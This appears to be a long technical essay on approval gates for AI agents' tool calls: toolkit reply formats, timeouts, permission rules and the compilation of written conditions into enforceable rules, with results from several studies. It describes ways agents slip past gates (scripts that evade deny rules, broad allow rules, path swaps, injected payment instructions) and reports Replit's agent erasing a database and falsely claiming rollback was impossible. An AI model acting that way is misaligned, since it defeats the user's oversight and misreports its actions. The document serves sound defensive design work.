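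*Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK*, a nocode.tech opinion piece that summarises Alders's analysis of the program's code, reports that the timer applied neither to tool permissions nor to the approval of plans. The title is misleading because the timer did not approve either one. It affected only questions whose answers go to the model as text. But the dialog for these questions showed its countdown only in the last 20 seconds, and if someone had answered some of a set of questions, the tool submitted those answers and the model guessed the rest.

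The exemption did little for people who had turned off permission prompts or allowed their deployment commands in advance, since no later check would have caught a wrong guess at "staging or production?". Thariq wrote that he had not intended the question tool as a safety gate, but that it had become one for some users. Both claims seem right, and those users were relying on a dialog that had never been binding.

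The timer addressed a real problem. Users had complained that a question could block a long job, and even one commenter who disliked the change described coming back hours later to find that Claude had stopped early on to ask something. But a question about the task often has no safe default. An unanswered approval request can be treated as a denial, because doing nothing is one of the two choices. "Staging or production?" doesn't include that choice, so the model has to choose when time runs out. A developer could add "neither, work on something else" to such questions and make that the default.

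Claude Code now has a similar setting for approval requests. Since 6 November 2026, users can have it deny any call that would otherwise wait on a permission prompt, and the agent then continues with the rest of its work. Anthropic says questions again stay open until the user answers, unless the user sets a time limit. Cursor had already reversed a similar decision. Its recent versions no longer skip unanswered questions, according to a reply in the thread *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* on its forum.

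### Actions and effects that a gate misses

An approval check can stop only the actions that are routed through it. The UT Austin lecture gives the example of a grading program that directly contacts Canvas, a course-management system. The program's request is not a tool call, so the harness's permission rules do not apply to it. AI SDK's approvals cover the tools that the toolkit runs, but not those that a model provider runs on its own servers. In Claude Code, a deny rule can protect a folder named `/secrets` from the file tools and from common shell commands, but a script that Claude runs can still open a file there and write to it. Broad allow rules are therefore riskier than they look. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of Codex users in its internal traffic allow every command that begins with "python", and such a command can run any script.

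On 9 November 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that tool calls from "mods", a kind of extension, raise no permission prompt even if the user has written an ask rule. In two of the permission modes, mods that Claude writes also turn on without asking. Deny rules still apply to their calls. In those modes, a user who wants to be sure that a tool stays out of reach needs a deny rule, because an ask rule no longer guarantees a prompt.

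The sturdier fix is to enforce the restriction below the harness. The operating system can limit which files a script can reach, regardless of how the script opens them. Credentials can limit access to remote systems. If only the service that runs approved migrations has the production password, an agent that gets around the harness still can't log in to the production database. The Replit agent had a single credential that worked for both the development and live databases.

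The person can judge only what the screen shows. A long command may run off the edge of a terminal, hiding a dangerous part at the end. Since 30 October 2026, Claude Code has refused approvals from its list of recently blocked calls if the person can't read the whole call, including when the window is too short to display it. A harness may also clean up or convert the arguments before it shows them. AI SDK repeats the conversion when the conversation resumes and rejects the call if the result differs from what the person approved. Even when the screen shows everything, people who answer many requests often don't read it.

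Even a complete display may not reveal what an action will do. `npm run db:push` runs whatever script the project has stored as `db:push`, against whichever database the project's settings point to. The command's text, and therefore its digest, is the same whether that database is a scratch copy or the live one. The migration call has the same problem. If a colleague adds a migration file after the person approves the call, the arguments still match and the added migration also runs.

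A file path can also come to refer to a different file after a permission check, even though the arguments stay the same. Anthropic's *Changelog* records a fix for a case in which Claude Code checked permission for a file inside the working folder, the path was then replaced with a link to a location outside that folder, and the file tools followed the link.

The UT Austin design deals with this by making the approved object much more detailed than a tool call. To publish a make-up quiz, the agent has to list the students, the opening and closing times and a digest of the questions, as well as the conditions that no student has attempted the quiz and that it is still unpublished. The gate checks these facts again immediately before it acts, and if one has changed, it discards the approval and prepares a new request. For the migration, the agent would list a digest of every migration file,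 the name of the actual database and the current version of its tables. A small gap remains between the last check and the action. The method also can't cover an effect that nobody thought to list, such as a migration that locks the orders table for an hour.

For that reason, the lecture adds a receipt, in which the software records the effects it predicted and then the effects it observed. The observations have to come from the affected system because an agent's own report can be wrong. After erasing SaaStr's records, Replit's agent reported that a rollback was impossible, but the restore worked.

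## Forms that combine a fixed choice with a written note

Most toolkits for building agents accept a binding decision and an advisory note in the same reply. This lets people explain themselves and still give a firm "no". It also makes a new mistake possible, in which a person types a condition into the text box and then presses a button that overrides it.

### Response formats in use

Five toolkits give a good sample of the formats. The Claude Agent SDK and the OpenAI Agents SDK come from companies that make models, and OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes how approvals work in the latter. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* covers middleware, code that runs between an agent's steps and can pause it. mistral.rs' *Permissions & approvals* covers a program for running language models on one's own machines. The fifth is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that connects agents to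 outside programs called servers, which supply tools and data. The protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) specifies how a server can show the user a form.

| Field in the reply | Where it exists | Does code act on it? | Does the model read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or deny | Claude Agent SDK, OpenAI Agents SDK, LangChain, mistral.rs | Yes, it runs or blocks the call | Only the outcome |
| Approve and remember | Claude Agent SDK, OpenAI Agents SDK, mistral.rs | Yes, on later calls too | No |
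| Edited arguments | Claude Agent SDK, LangChain | Yes, it runs the edited call | In LangChain, as a notice |
| Message with a denial | Claude Agent SDK, OpenAI Agents SDK, LangChain, mistral.rs | No | Yes |
| Comment with an approval | Claude Code | No | Yes, after the call has run |
| Reply in place of a tool's result | LangChain | It skips the tool | Yes, as a successful result |
| Chosen option or typed "Other" answer | Claude Agent SDK | No | Yes |
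| Accept, decline or cancel | MCP | Yes, in the server | If the server passes it on |
| Form fields | MCP | If the server has code for them | If the server passes them on |

The scope of "approve and remember" differs between toolkits. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a remembered approval or denial applies to every later call to the same tool in that run. In mistral.rs, choosing "Always" turns off approval requests for the rest of the session, so someone who chooses it for one snippet of Python seems to approve later file operations as well. In the Claude Agent SDK, the application sends back a permission rule that the harness suggested, and the wording of that rule determines which later calls skip the approval request.

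Editing lets the person correct the call directly. LangChain's newer mode, which pauses separately for each call, checks that an edited call still uses the same tool. For most tools defined in the usual way, it also checks that the arguments have the right form. If either check fails, LangChain saves nothing, and the person can correct the edit. A mistyped file path can still pass because it is valid text, and nobody reviews it except the person who typed it. In LangChain's example, the reviewer can edit a file write but can only approve or reject a database query.

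The model's context also needs to include the edit, because the conversation still contains the call the model originally wrote. If the person changed the target from production to staging and the result said only "migration complete", the model could reasonably treat production as done. In the newer mode, LangChain puts a notice before the result with the arguments that actually ran and the instruction "Do not re-issue your original call." Developers can reword the notice or turn it off. LangChain also advises reviewers to keep edits small, since a large change may lead the model to reconsider its approach and run the tool again.

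A denial message often comes from the developer instead of the person. OpenAI's sample program prompts the person only for "y" or "N", and the toolkit fills in a standard rejection text unless the developer supplies another. The Python example for mistral.rs always sends "The user denied this action." LangChain's default message tells the model not to retry the call unless the user asks. That suits someone who wants the action abandoned, but misleads the model if the person only meant "later". For actions with side effects, LangChain advises a message that makes clear whether the agent should give up, ask a question or try something safer. An application could offer those three choices as buttons, which would save typing and make clear what the person wants.

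LangChain's "respond" option is for tools whose only purpose is to ask the person something. The middleware skips the tool and gives the model the typed text as the tool's successful result. If an application offered this option for a deletion and the person typed "no, keep these", the deletion would not run, but the model would receive that text as the output of a successful deletion. LangChain therefore warns developers not to use "respond" for denials.

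Claude can ask up to four multiple-choice questions at a time, each with two to four options, and Anthropic suggests adding an "Other" choice for typed answers. The answers go to the model as text, so although these questions can also look like a binding form, clicking an option such as "Staging" restricts the agent no more than typing it would.

### Forms whose fields go to code

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets code receive more of the reply. When an agent calls a tool, the server can respond by requesting more information, with a message and a list of fields. The software on the user's side shows the form and then repeats the call with the answers attached, so they reach the server's code without the model having to interpret them. A field can hold text, a number, a yes/no value or a choice from a fixed list, and a text field can require a date and time. MCP doesn't allow nested fields,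 so that the forms stay easy to display.

A server that runs migrations could use this to ask for the target and the earliest start time. Its code would then read "staging" as a value, much as a gate reads `false`. The protocol also lets the server set default values, which the form should show already filled in. If the default target is production, someone who hurries through the form will accept production.

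The user can accept, decline or cancel, where "cancel" means closing the form without choosing. Servers must handle a refusal, but each server's programmer writes the code for this. In a short Ruby example from Model Context Protocol, the server branches on the three values and, after a refusal, returns only the text "User declined".

Unlike the other toolkits, MCP attaches the person's words to "accept", and a declined form typically has no content. The Agent Client Protocol, a related standard for connecting code editors to agents, uses the same three actions and has receivers ignore any content sent with a refusal. A person who declines therefore has no standard place to write why. A server could work around this by putting the decision inside the form, with one field for "run" or "don't run" and another for the reason. But the person would then have to accept the form to refuse the action,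 and a program that treated "accept" as permission would run the action.

### Notes on denials and notes on approvals

Suppose the person denies `run_migration(target="production")` and adds "use staging, after tonight's backup". If the model misreads the note, it might propose production again or staging immediately. Either proposal is a new tool call that has to pass the gate, so the misreading only means that the person has to review another request.

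If the person approves the same call and adds the same note, the migration runs in production even if the model understands the note correctly. Claude Code sends such a note only after the result, but sending it earlier wouldn't make the condition binding, because the gate would still have an approval for the unchanged call.

A written note is safer with a denial than with an approval. A note on a denial adds information while the action stays blocked, but a condition written on an approval doesn't limit the permission, because the gate can't process it and has already granted the permission in full. The documented replies for LangChain, the OpenAI Agents SDK and mistral.rs provide a message with a denial but not with an approval. This may be only because an approved call already returns a result to the model.

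Some comments on approvals are harmless, such as "yes, and tell me how long it takes". A simple test is whether the person would still want the call to run now, exactly as shown, if nobody read the comment. If so, the comment can go to the model as a note. If not, the reply isn't an approval of this call, even if it starts with "yes".

This gives a rule for designers. A condition on an approval must become one of these before anything runs:

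- **An edited argument**, if the condition corresponds to a value in the call.
- **A checked rule**, if code can test the condition before it releases the call.
- **A denial with a request to resubmit**, in every other case.

An application can't tell whether a comment contains a condition without interpreting it, which the fixed choice was meant to make unnecessary. It can avoid this by offering the text box only with "Deny", or by labelling the approval button "Run exactly this now". If someone types a comment and then presses that button, the application could warn that the comment won't limit the call and ask for confirmation, though this would add a click for people whose comments contain no condition.

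LangChain's documentation has a good example of the rule, though it doesn't present it as one. An agent proposes two calls in the same turn, one that writes old orders to an archive file and one that deletes them from the database. The sample code approves the first and rejects the second with the message "Archive the rows before deleting them." If the person had approved both and written "archive first" in a comment, the approvals would not have made the deletion wait for the file.

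### Applying the rule to the migration

The reply in the running example was "Yes, but only on staging, and after tonight's backup." Editing the target to `staging` meets the first condition, but the edited call then runs immediately, at four in the afternoon, hours before the backup. With an edit alone, the call would therefore be recorded as approved even though it broke the second condition.

The second condition needs a check, and none of the five toolkits documents a choice that means "approve, but not before". With the Claude Agent SDK's `canUseTool` callback, which can wait indefinitely, an application could:

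1. record that the person wants staging and tonight's backup;
2. keep the agent paused and ask the backup system for the status of tonight's job;
3. return "allow" with the target changed to `staging` once that job has succeeded;
4. return "deny" with an explanation if the job fails.

The model can't shorten this wait or mistake last night's backup for tonight's, because it has no part in the decision. However, somebody has to write the connection to the backup system, and the agent does no other work while it waits. An approval can also expire during a long wait. Under the 15-minute limit in the UT Austin design, an approval given at four would expire long before the backup finished at two in the morning. The designer would have to start the 15 minutes when the backup finishes, or have the system ask the person again.

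An MCP form could record both conditions without connecting to the backup system if the person chose "staging" and entered a start time of 2:30 a.m. But that time would only be a guess about when the backup will be done, so if the backup ran late, the migration would start before it finished.

A denial with a message, such as "Not production. Propose this again for staging once tonight's backup has finished", takes no extra programming. If the model proposes the staging migration before the backup has finished, the person sees the request and can refuse again. But a model that follows the instruction correctly will send its request at two in the morning, and the migration will wait until the person wakes up. That delay seems acceptable for most migrations on a test system. A denial with a message also works for conditions about what happens after the call starts. A gate can't check a condition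 like "Yes, unless it locks the orders table for more than a minute" beforehand, but the person can deny the call and ask for a version with a time limit on locks.

### Where the rule fails

A misread note on a denial does little harm only if the model's next action also needs approval. After the person denies `run_migration`, the model might make the same changes to the tables with a Python script that a broad allow rule approves automatically.

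An earlier approval can have the same effect. Suppose a person approves an agent's staging migration and, expecting several more like it, chooses to remember the decision. The OpenAI Agents SDK stores the approval for the tool, whatever the arguments, so a later call with `target="production"` runs without a new approval. Any condition the person writes in a comment in the meantime is only advice. The rule has to apply to remembered permissions as well as to single calls, so "always, but only on staging" needs a stored rule that names staging.

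Even a rejection can fail to stop a call if the surrounding code has a mistake. In LangChain, developers can supply a function that determines from a call's details whether to ask a person for approval. The middleware runs this function before it pauses and again when the agent resumes. If the second result is that approval isn't needed, the tool runs and the middleware ignores the person's answer, even a rejection. LangChain requires the function to give the same result for the same call each time. A developer could accidentally break that requirement, for example with a function that requires approval only outside office hours. If office hours start at 9:00, a call that the agent proposed at 8:55 and the person rejected at 9:05 would run.

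LangChain's default mode collects all the calls from one turn and matches the person's decisions to them by position. If an application sorts the requests by risk for display and returns the answers in that order, a "yes" can be applied to the wrong call. A newer mode, which LangChain recommends for new agents, matches each answer to its call by an identifier.

### Code review on GitHub

Programmers have long used a form that separates the decision from written remarks. On GitHub, a site for storing and reviewing code, a programmer proposes a change as a pull request, and others review it before anyone merges it into the main version. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* lists three decisions for the reviewer: comment, approve or request changes. The reviewer can also write remarks on specific lines and suggest exact replacements. People read the remarks, and GitHub's software can act on the decision.

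How firmly the decision binds depends on the repository's settings. According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, "Request changes" is only informational unless the repository has a rule that requires pull requests. With that rule, a request for changes from someone with write access blocks the merge until the same person approves. Owners and administrators can still merge if that reviewer has left or is unavailable. GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) describes a setting that limits who can bypass a reviewer's decision by dismissing the review.

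On GitHub, an ordinary comment doesn't block a merge, however alarming it is. *New tools to discover and resolve pull request conversations now generally available* (GitHub, 2021) announced an optional setting that blocks a merge until every conversation on the pull request is marked "resolved". The software checks only that status, not whether the author did what the comment asked.

Conditions on approvals cause the same trouble here. A reviewer who approves and writes "fix the error message before merging" has permitted the merge even if the message isn't fixed. Another optional setting makes this worse by cancelling an approval when someone adds new code to the pull request, so that the approval covers only the code the reviewer saw, much like the digest in a gate. An author who fixes the error message loses the approval and needs a new review, while an author who ignores the comment can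 merge immediately. A reviewer who wants the fix should choose "Request changes", GitHub's version of a denial with a request to resubmit.

GitHub also doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests. A person who assigns a task to Copilot, GitHub's AI agent, can't approve the resulting pull request, and Copilot's own approvals don't count towards the required number. Agent products rarely need to be this strict, since the person who gives an agent a task on their own laptop is usually the only one available to approve its actions. A bad merge is easier to reverse than an erased database, so ignoring a comment often has milder consequences on GitHub.

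### What a written reason adds

A denial would block an action even without a message, so whether the text field is worth building depends on how much the reason helps the agent finish the work acceptably.

*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) measured this for a gate that attaches reasons to its denials. A model labels each proposed tool call, for example by whether its arguments fit the user's request, and fixed rules turn the labels into "allow" or "deny". In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to refund $1,500 to Bob, but an attacker named Eve has planted a note in the transaction history with instructions to send her the money. When the agent tries to pay Eve, the gate blocks the transfer and returns a warning that the user never named this recipient. The agent can then pay Bob.

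To find out what the reasons contribute, Ma and colleagues selected 70 attack cases in which the gate had denied a call. They ran these again with three kinds of denial, using the model MiniMax-M2.7:

| What the agent received | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed after a denial | Runs with repeated denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A structured reason | 60.00% | 0.00% | 50.00% | 56.25% |
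| "Tool call denied" | 52.86% | 0.00% | 32.50% | 70.00% |
| Nothing | 50.00% | 2.86% | 34.88% | 76.74% |

The last two columns count only the runs in which a denial occurred. The reasons did not weaken the gate, because a repeated proposal must meet the same rules whatever the agent has read.

The benefit is less certain than it looks from the percentages, which correspond to 42, 37 and 35 completed tasks out of 70. Even if the structured reasons turned five failures into completions and caused no new failures, a standard paired test would give a p-value of about 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The repeated denials point in the same direction as the task completions, and they would matter more if a person were reviewing the actions, since each one would be another request to answer.

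In July 2026, Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, found a much larger effect in a simpler setting. They had two small models play 50 text-based adventure games, in which the model writes a plan of up to four commands and a program runs it. If a command was invalid, the program rejected the plan and the model tried again, with at most four attempts per game. The experiment varied what the model learned about the failure:

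| Feedback after a failed plan | Games won, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The original error message | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Typed fields with the place of the error and the rejected command | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| The place, the command and a list of valid alternatives, in prose | 35 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| The same information in typed fields | 36 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

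*Typed fields* here means a record in which each piece of information has a name. For the Qwen model, typed fields raised the success rate by 44 percentage points over the plain error message, and prose with the same content raised it by 42. For the Llama model, both raised it by 42 points. The content of the feedback evidently mattered far more than its form. The models needed somewhat fewer attempts with typed fields, but Ray and Goyal also included a label for the type of failure in those fields, so the two kinds of feedback differed in more than form.

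Showing the model where it went wrong barely helped, but adding the list of valid commands raised success by 36 and 40 points. In a subset of 15 games, models that saw only the error message won no more games with eight attempts than with four.

This suggests that an approver who writes "staging is fine once the backup is done" will help the agent more than one who writes "not production". It also suggests that approvers don't need to learn a special syntax for notes. Typed fields are worth adding when code has to act on the content, but the model can work from ordinary sentences.

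Software generated the feedback in both experiments, and a person's notes would differ. The program in the games could list up to twelve commands certain to be valid at that point, whereas a person may know only one acceptable alternative and may be wrong about it. But a person can supply facts that no checking program has, such as what went wrong with the last migration. Models stronger than the two in the games might find the alternatives without help.

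Some evidence bears indirectly on notes written by people. Pochampally's models nearly always followed a reply that changed the action, but those replies came from a script. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which letting agents ask for clarification improved their success on tasks by up to 74%. Those agents got answers to their own questions, whereas a person who denies a call has to guess what the agent needs to know. A more direct test would give people the same approval requests with and without a text field, then count finished tasks, repeated requests and actions that broke a condition someone had written.

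## Turning written conditions into rules that code can check

A sentence such as "only on staging, and after tonight's backup" can guide a model, but a gate can enforce it only after someone turns it into a test that code can run. A programmer could write the test by hand, but rarely in the time it takes to answer an approval request. In *policy compilation*, a language model translates the person's words into a rule, software checks that the rule can work, and the person confirms what it means. Ordinary code then enforces the rule. The model interprets the reply only once, before anything runs, and produces a short rule that people and programs can inspect.

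### From a reply to a rule

Take the reply to the migration request again: "Yes, but only on staging, and after tonight's backup."

The model starts by translating the reply, using a fixed vocabulary of tests that programmers have prepared. If the vocabulary can compare an argument with a value and look up the status of a scheduled job, the model might draft this rule:

Allow `run_migration` once if `target` = `staging` and the status of tonight's `orders-nightly` job = `succeeded`.

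Models seem to turn single sentences into rules fairly well. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, describes a small test in which a model turned the same policy sentence into a rule five times. All five rules passed six hidden test cases, though the model first had to repair a syntax error in two of the rules. In a larger set of drafts, error messages that named the fix raised successful repairs from 8 of 15 to 14 of 15.

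Software then checks the draft against the agent's tools. `run_migration` exists, it takes an argument named `target`, and `staging` is a value it accepts, so the gate can enforce the first condition from the call alone. Checking the second condition also requires the job's status from the backup system. If nothing supplies that status, the condition can never become true, and software can detect this before the rule takes effect. The system should then keep the migration blocked and tell the person that it can't check the backup.

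The next step is a *read-back*, in which the system shows the person how it understood their reply and asks them to confirm it before it takes effect, much as a pilot repeats a controller's instruction. In this example, the read-back could be "Allow one migration, on staging only, after the `orders-nightly` backup that starts at 1:00 a.m. has succeeded. Block it until then." The person might notice that `orders-nightly` is the wrong job, which no check of the tools would reveal.

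Code should generate the read-back from the rule with a fixed template. If the model wrote the read-back, it could describe the person's reply correctly even though its rule was wrong. The person should confirm with a button, because a typed answer would also need interpreting.

After that, the gate applies the rule without a model. It blocks production calls at any hour, blocks staging calls at 4 p.m., and allows one staging call after the backup succeeds.

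### How systems derive rules from what users want

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 research systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions. They sorted the systems by how each one gets from the user's input to the rule it applies internally:

| Derivation | Where the internal rule comes from | Systems | In the migration example |
|---|---|---|---|
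| Exact | The user's own setting is the rule | 9 | The person picks "staging" from a menu |
| Deterministic | Ordinary code translates the setting | 2 | The person ticks "test systems", and code expands this to a list of servers |
| Compiled by AI | A model translates an explicit instruction | 4 | The person types "only on staging" |
| Predicted by AI | A model infers the rule from the task or context | 7 | The person types nothing about environments, and the model guesses that production is off limits |

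One system appears in three of these rows, and another derives no internal rule. The user has the most control in the top row and the least in the bottom one. But "exact" doesn't mean code enforces the rule. GuardAgent, one of the nine, keeps the user's plain sentence as its policy and has a model write new enforcement code for each request.

Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in systems: little effort for the user, formal rules and deterministic enforcement. Each quality is common, appearing in 12, 11 and 12 systems respectively, but they conclude that no system fully combines all three. Typing a sentence is easy, but a model then has to interpret it. Formal languages are precise but take time to learn.

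FORGE, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) present in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, makes this conclusion less clear-cut. Michael and Roesner list it under plain-language input, formal rules and deterministic enforcement, but they don't explain why it falls short of combining all three. In FORGE, a model translates instructions into Datalog, a logic language for querying databases, and a monitor evaluates the Datalog rules before each action. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the translation "carries no formal guarantee", which may be why the combination is incomplete. Translation is the weak point of policy compilation because a gate enforces a mistranslated rule as reliably as a correct one.

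### The rule format in NOMOS

The most detailed measurements of that weak point come from Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*. Their compiler turns a company's written policy into a gate for an agent's tool calls. Each rule has five parts:

*r* = (id, type, tools, predicate, clause)

The *predicate* is a named test that code can evaluate, and the *clause* is the original policy sentence, included so that people can audit the rule. The type is either "forbidden", which blocks the listed tools while the predicate is true, or "precondition", which blocks them until it is true. For example, the airline policy requires the agent to list the details of any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes". NOMOS compiles this into a precondition with the predicate `user_confirmed`, which covers six tools that book, cancel, change or compensate.

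When a fact is missing, a precondition blocks the call, but a forbidden rule lets it through because the gate can't establish that the forbidden situation exists. "After tonight's backup" should therefore be a precondition. Writing it as "forbidden while the backup is running" would allow the migration at four in the afternoon, before the backup has started.

The gate takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages. If the agent writes that the user has approved a transfer, perhaps because an attacker planted that sentence in a document, the gate ignores the claim.

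Each confirmation covers only one attempt at a change, even if the attempt fails. In a recorded case, a customer confirmed a flight booking, the booking tool rejected the data format, and the agent tried again without telling the customer. The gate correctly blocked the retry under its rules. The agent handled the refusal poorly, because it could have asked the customer to confirm again but instead apologised for "a system restriction" and transferred the customer to a human agent.

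Only one stage of the compiler uses a model. Code splits the policy into clauses, and the model proposes rules for them, choosing from a closed list of conditions. The model does this five times, and code keeps only the rules that a majority of runs produce. The model can only describe when to block, and code determines the rule's type from that description. In earlier versions that let the model write freely, some rules were reversed and blocked what the policy permitted.

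### Defects in the rules that models write

Yu and colleagues compiled the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. Before enforcing anything, they checked each proposed rule against the names and arguments of the tools. These checks found that 36.7% of the raw airline rules and 13.2% of the raw retail rules were structurally defective:

| Defect | Airline (79 raw rules) | Retail (53 raw rules) |
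|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tools that could satisfy the rule | 0 | 4 |
| Requires confirmation just to look something up | 5 | 0 |
| Tests an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| Depends on something no tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Covers all tools and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 7 |

A reasonable written policy can be turned into an unusable rule. One retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model proposed blocking every tool until then, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so the agent could never have authenticated anyone and every tool would have stayed blocked. The compiler repaired the rule by removing those two tools from the list of blocked tools.

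After repairs, rejections and the merging of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate test with all the checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function. A larger commercial model also produced some of the same defects, so the checks are still needed with a better translator. Because the checks examine rules one at a time, they can miss a deadlock in which two rules each block the tool that would satisfy the other.

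A rule can also be well formed and mean the wrong thing. A telecom policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they make sense. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying recorded conversations through the gate. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations where the agent had completed its task. For a company with old transcripts, this test is effective and takes little effort. A person who types a new condition has no transcripts to replay, so the read-back has to catch such errors.

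### One "yes" for one action or for several

To measure the gate's effect, Yu and colleagues wrote a separate checker by hand, covering 16 airline clauses and 11 retail clauses. It counted how many of the agent's changes to bookings, orders and accounts broke the policy. The result depends on whether each change needs its own "yes" from the customer (the per-action reading) or one "yes" covers all the changes the agent has just announced (the batch reading).

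| Domain | What one "yes" covers | Violations without the gate | Violations with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | One action | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Airline | The announced batch | 36.8% | 2.6% |
| Retail | One action | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Retail | The announced batch | 13.6% | 5.3% |

The gate helps under both readings, but about half of the apparent misbehaviour without it comes from counting a second change made on the same "yes" as a violation. Missing confirmations also caused 61% of the gate's 226 airline blocks and 84% of its 208 retail blocks.

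The per-action reading is safer, but it can be too strict. If an agent lists three changes and the customer says "yes", most people would think the customer had agreed to all three. The batch reading is too loose, because an agent could slip in a fourth change that it never mentioned. A gate could avoid both problems by storing the exact calls the agent listed and letting the "yes" cover each of them once.

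Airline violations fell partly because the agent made far fewer changes, 116 with the gate compared with 353 without it. This didn't make it less useful, as it completed 47.6% of its tasks with the gate and 39.2% without. That difference could be chance, but the agent was significantly more likely to succeed in repeated attempts at the same task with the gate. Retail success fell slightly, from 52.4% to 50.2%, which could also be chance.

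Most of the remaining violations came from gaps in the compiled rules. In retail, 21 of the 40 violations were of two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule, including one on where refunds may go. The gate gives no warning when its rules omit a clause.

### How the code recognises a "yes"

A rule that requires `user_confirmed` depends on the code that decides whether the user confirmed, which Yu and colleagues keep private. The gate calls no language model while the agent works, so that code probably uses some form of word matching. If so, it could wrongly count "Yes, but only on staging" as full consent, just as POLAR's consent check would. It's also unclear whether a "yes" has to match the particular change that the agent described. The hand-written checker skips the requirement to list the details first, because code can't verify that a message lists them.

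They do describe a related test, which checks whether the user asked for any change. For most tools, it searches the user's messages for verbs such as "update" or "pay". In one case, a user asked the agent to "add an event" to a calendar, and the gate blocked the action because "add" was not one of its search verbs. The test also doesn't establish which change the user wanted. In another case, the user had asked for an email, and the gate let the agent create a calendar event that an attacker had requested.

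Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, describe a similar check in a voice assistant for cars. The assistant needs the driver's consent to open a window wide while the air conditioning is on, so code searches the conversation for a question about the driver's intent that the driver answered "yes". If it finds none, it sends the proposed action back to the model. They point out that code can check whether the agent asked, but not whether it should have.

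Compiling a policy therefore doesn't remove the problem of interpreting free text if one of the facts is something the user said. A button avoids it. Palumbo and colleagues give this example of a Datalog rule:

`Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).`

The rule denies an action *a* if *a* is a protected call and no approval for it exists (`HasApproval` is false). Code can evaluate the whole rule without interpreting any text if `HasApproval` comes from a record of button presses. Searching the chat for "yes" instead makes the rule much weaker, though it looks just as rigorous.

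### The cost to legitimate tasks

A strict rule also blocks work that the user wants. Yu and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether agents follow instructions that attackers hide in emails, files and web pages. They wrote a one-page policy for each of its four settings and compiled it. The main rule lets the agent act only on recipients, channels and other targets that the user has named. The agent may also pay anyone in the account's transaction history.

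| Setting | Ordinary tasks completed without the gate | Ordinary tasks completed with the gate | Attacks that succeeded without the gate | Attacks that succeeded with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% | 46.5% | 0.0% |
| Office work | 87.5% | 65.0% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| Slack (team chat) | 90.5% | 14.3% | 70.5% | 0.0% |

The loss ranges from 5 to 76 percentage points. The differences for travel and banking could be due to chance, but those for office work and Slack are too large to be. Slack does so badly because its ordinary tasks often involve opening a link or messaging a channel that the agent found by reading, and the gate cannot distinguish these actions from an attack. The same happens in banking when a user asks the agent to pay a bill and the account number appears only in the bill.

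These figures probably overstate how many tasks would fail if the agent could check with a person. AgentDojo gives the agent one instruction and no one to ask afterwards. Yu and colleagues first required a separate confirmation in banking but dropped it because the benchmark couldn't provide one. In a real product, the gate could show the user the account number from the bill and ask whether to pay that account. Some of the failed tasks would then become extra approval requests, which take up the user's time but are better than failures.

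### What translation loses

Sometimes the model translates a condition correctly, but the enforcement system can't express it. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) measured this in a November study, *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*. They converted 714 sentences from the requirements of health-record, course-registration and conference systems into permissions for the Policy Machine, access-control software from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

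Their model fills in a template that records who may do what, to which resource and under what condition. Ordinary code then turns the template into permissions. The template can hold a condition such as "after registration closes", but the Policy Machine can't check it, so the standard export keeps the permission and moves the condition into a comment. As a result, 98 of the 715 permissions (13.7%) were broader than the text.

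The Policy Machine gave the expected answer to all 390 test requests, because the expected answers came from the compiled rules. A rule that is too broad can still allow unintended actions even when it is enforced correctly.

Habib and colleagues also tested a strict export, which they recommend for real use. It leaves out conditional permissions, which would allow too much without their conditions, and lists them for another program to check. It denied 23 of the requests that the standard export had granted. Both exports keep conditional prohibitions and apply them at all times, which blocks too much.

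The in-car assistant handles rules that it can't fully translate in another way, by downgrading them to advice. A model compiles the car's written policy once, and a second pass turns some of the rules into a form that code can run. For example, the policy requires the assistant to close any window more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. The compiled rule reads the window positions, compares each with 20%, and works out the exact calls to close the right windows. If the compiler can't validate the arguments of such a call, the rule becomes advice. That is reasonable for a reminder about windows, where an invalid call would achieve nothing, but it would be a poor choice for a condition on an approval, because the decision would go back to a model.

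Suppose that each of these systems received "after tonight's backup" but had no way to find out whether the backup had finished. Judging by their published designs, they would do the following:

| System | What it does with the condition | Could staging migrate at four in the afternoon? |
|---|---|---|
| Habib and colleagues, standard export | Keeps it as a comment | Yes |
| Habib and colleagues, strict export | Withholds the permission | No, unless another program checks the condition and allows it |
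| NOMOS | Rejects the rule, since nothing could satisfy it | Yes, unless another rule blocks it |
| In-car assistant | Downgrades the rule to advice | Yes, if the model misses or ignores the advice |
| FORGE | Treats the missing fact as false | No, if the rule denies migration without a finished backup |

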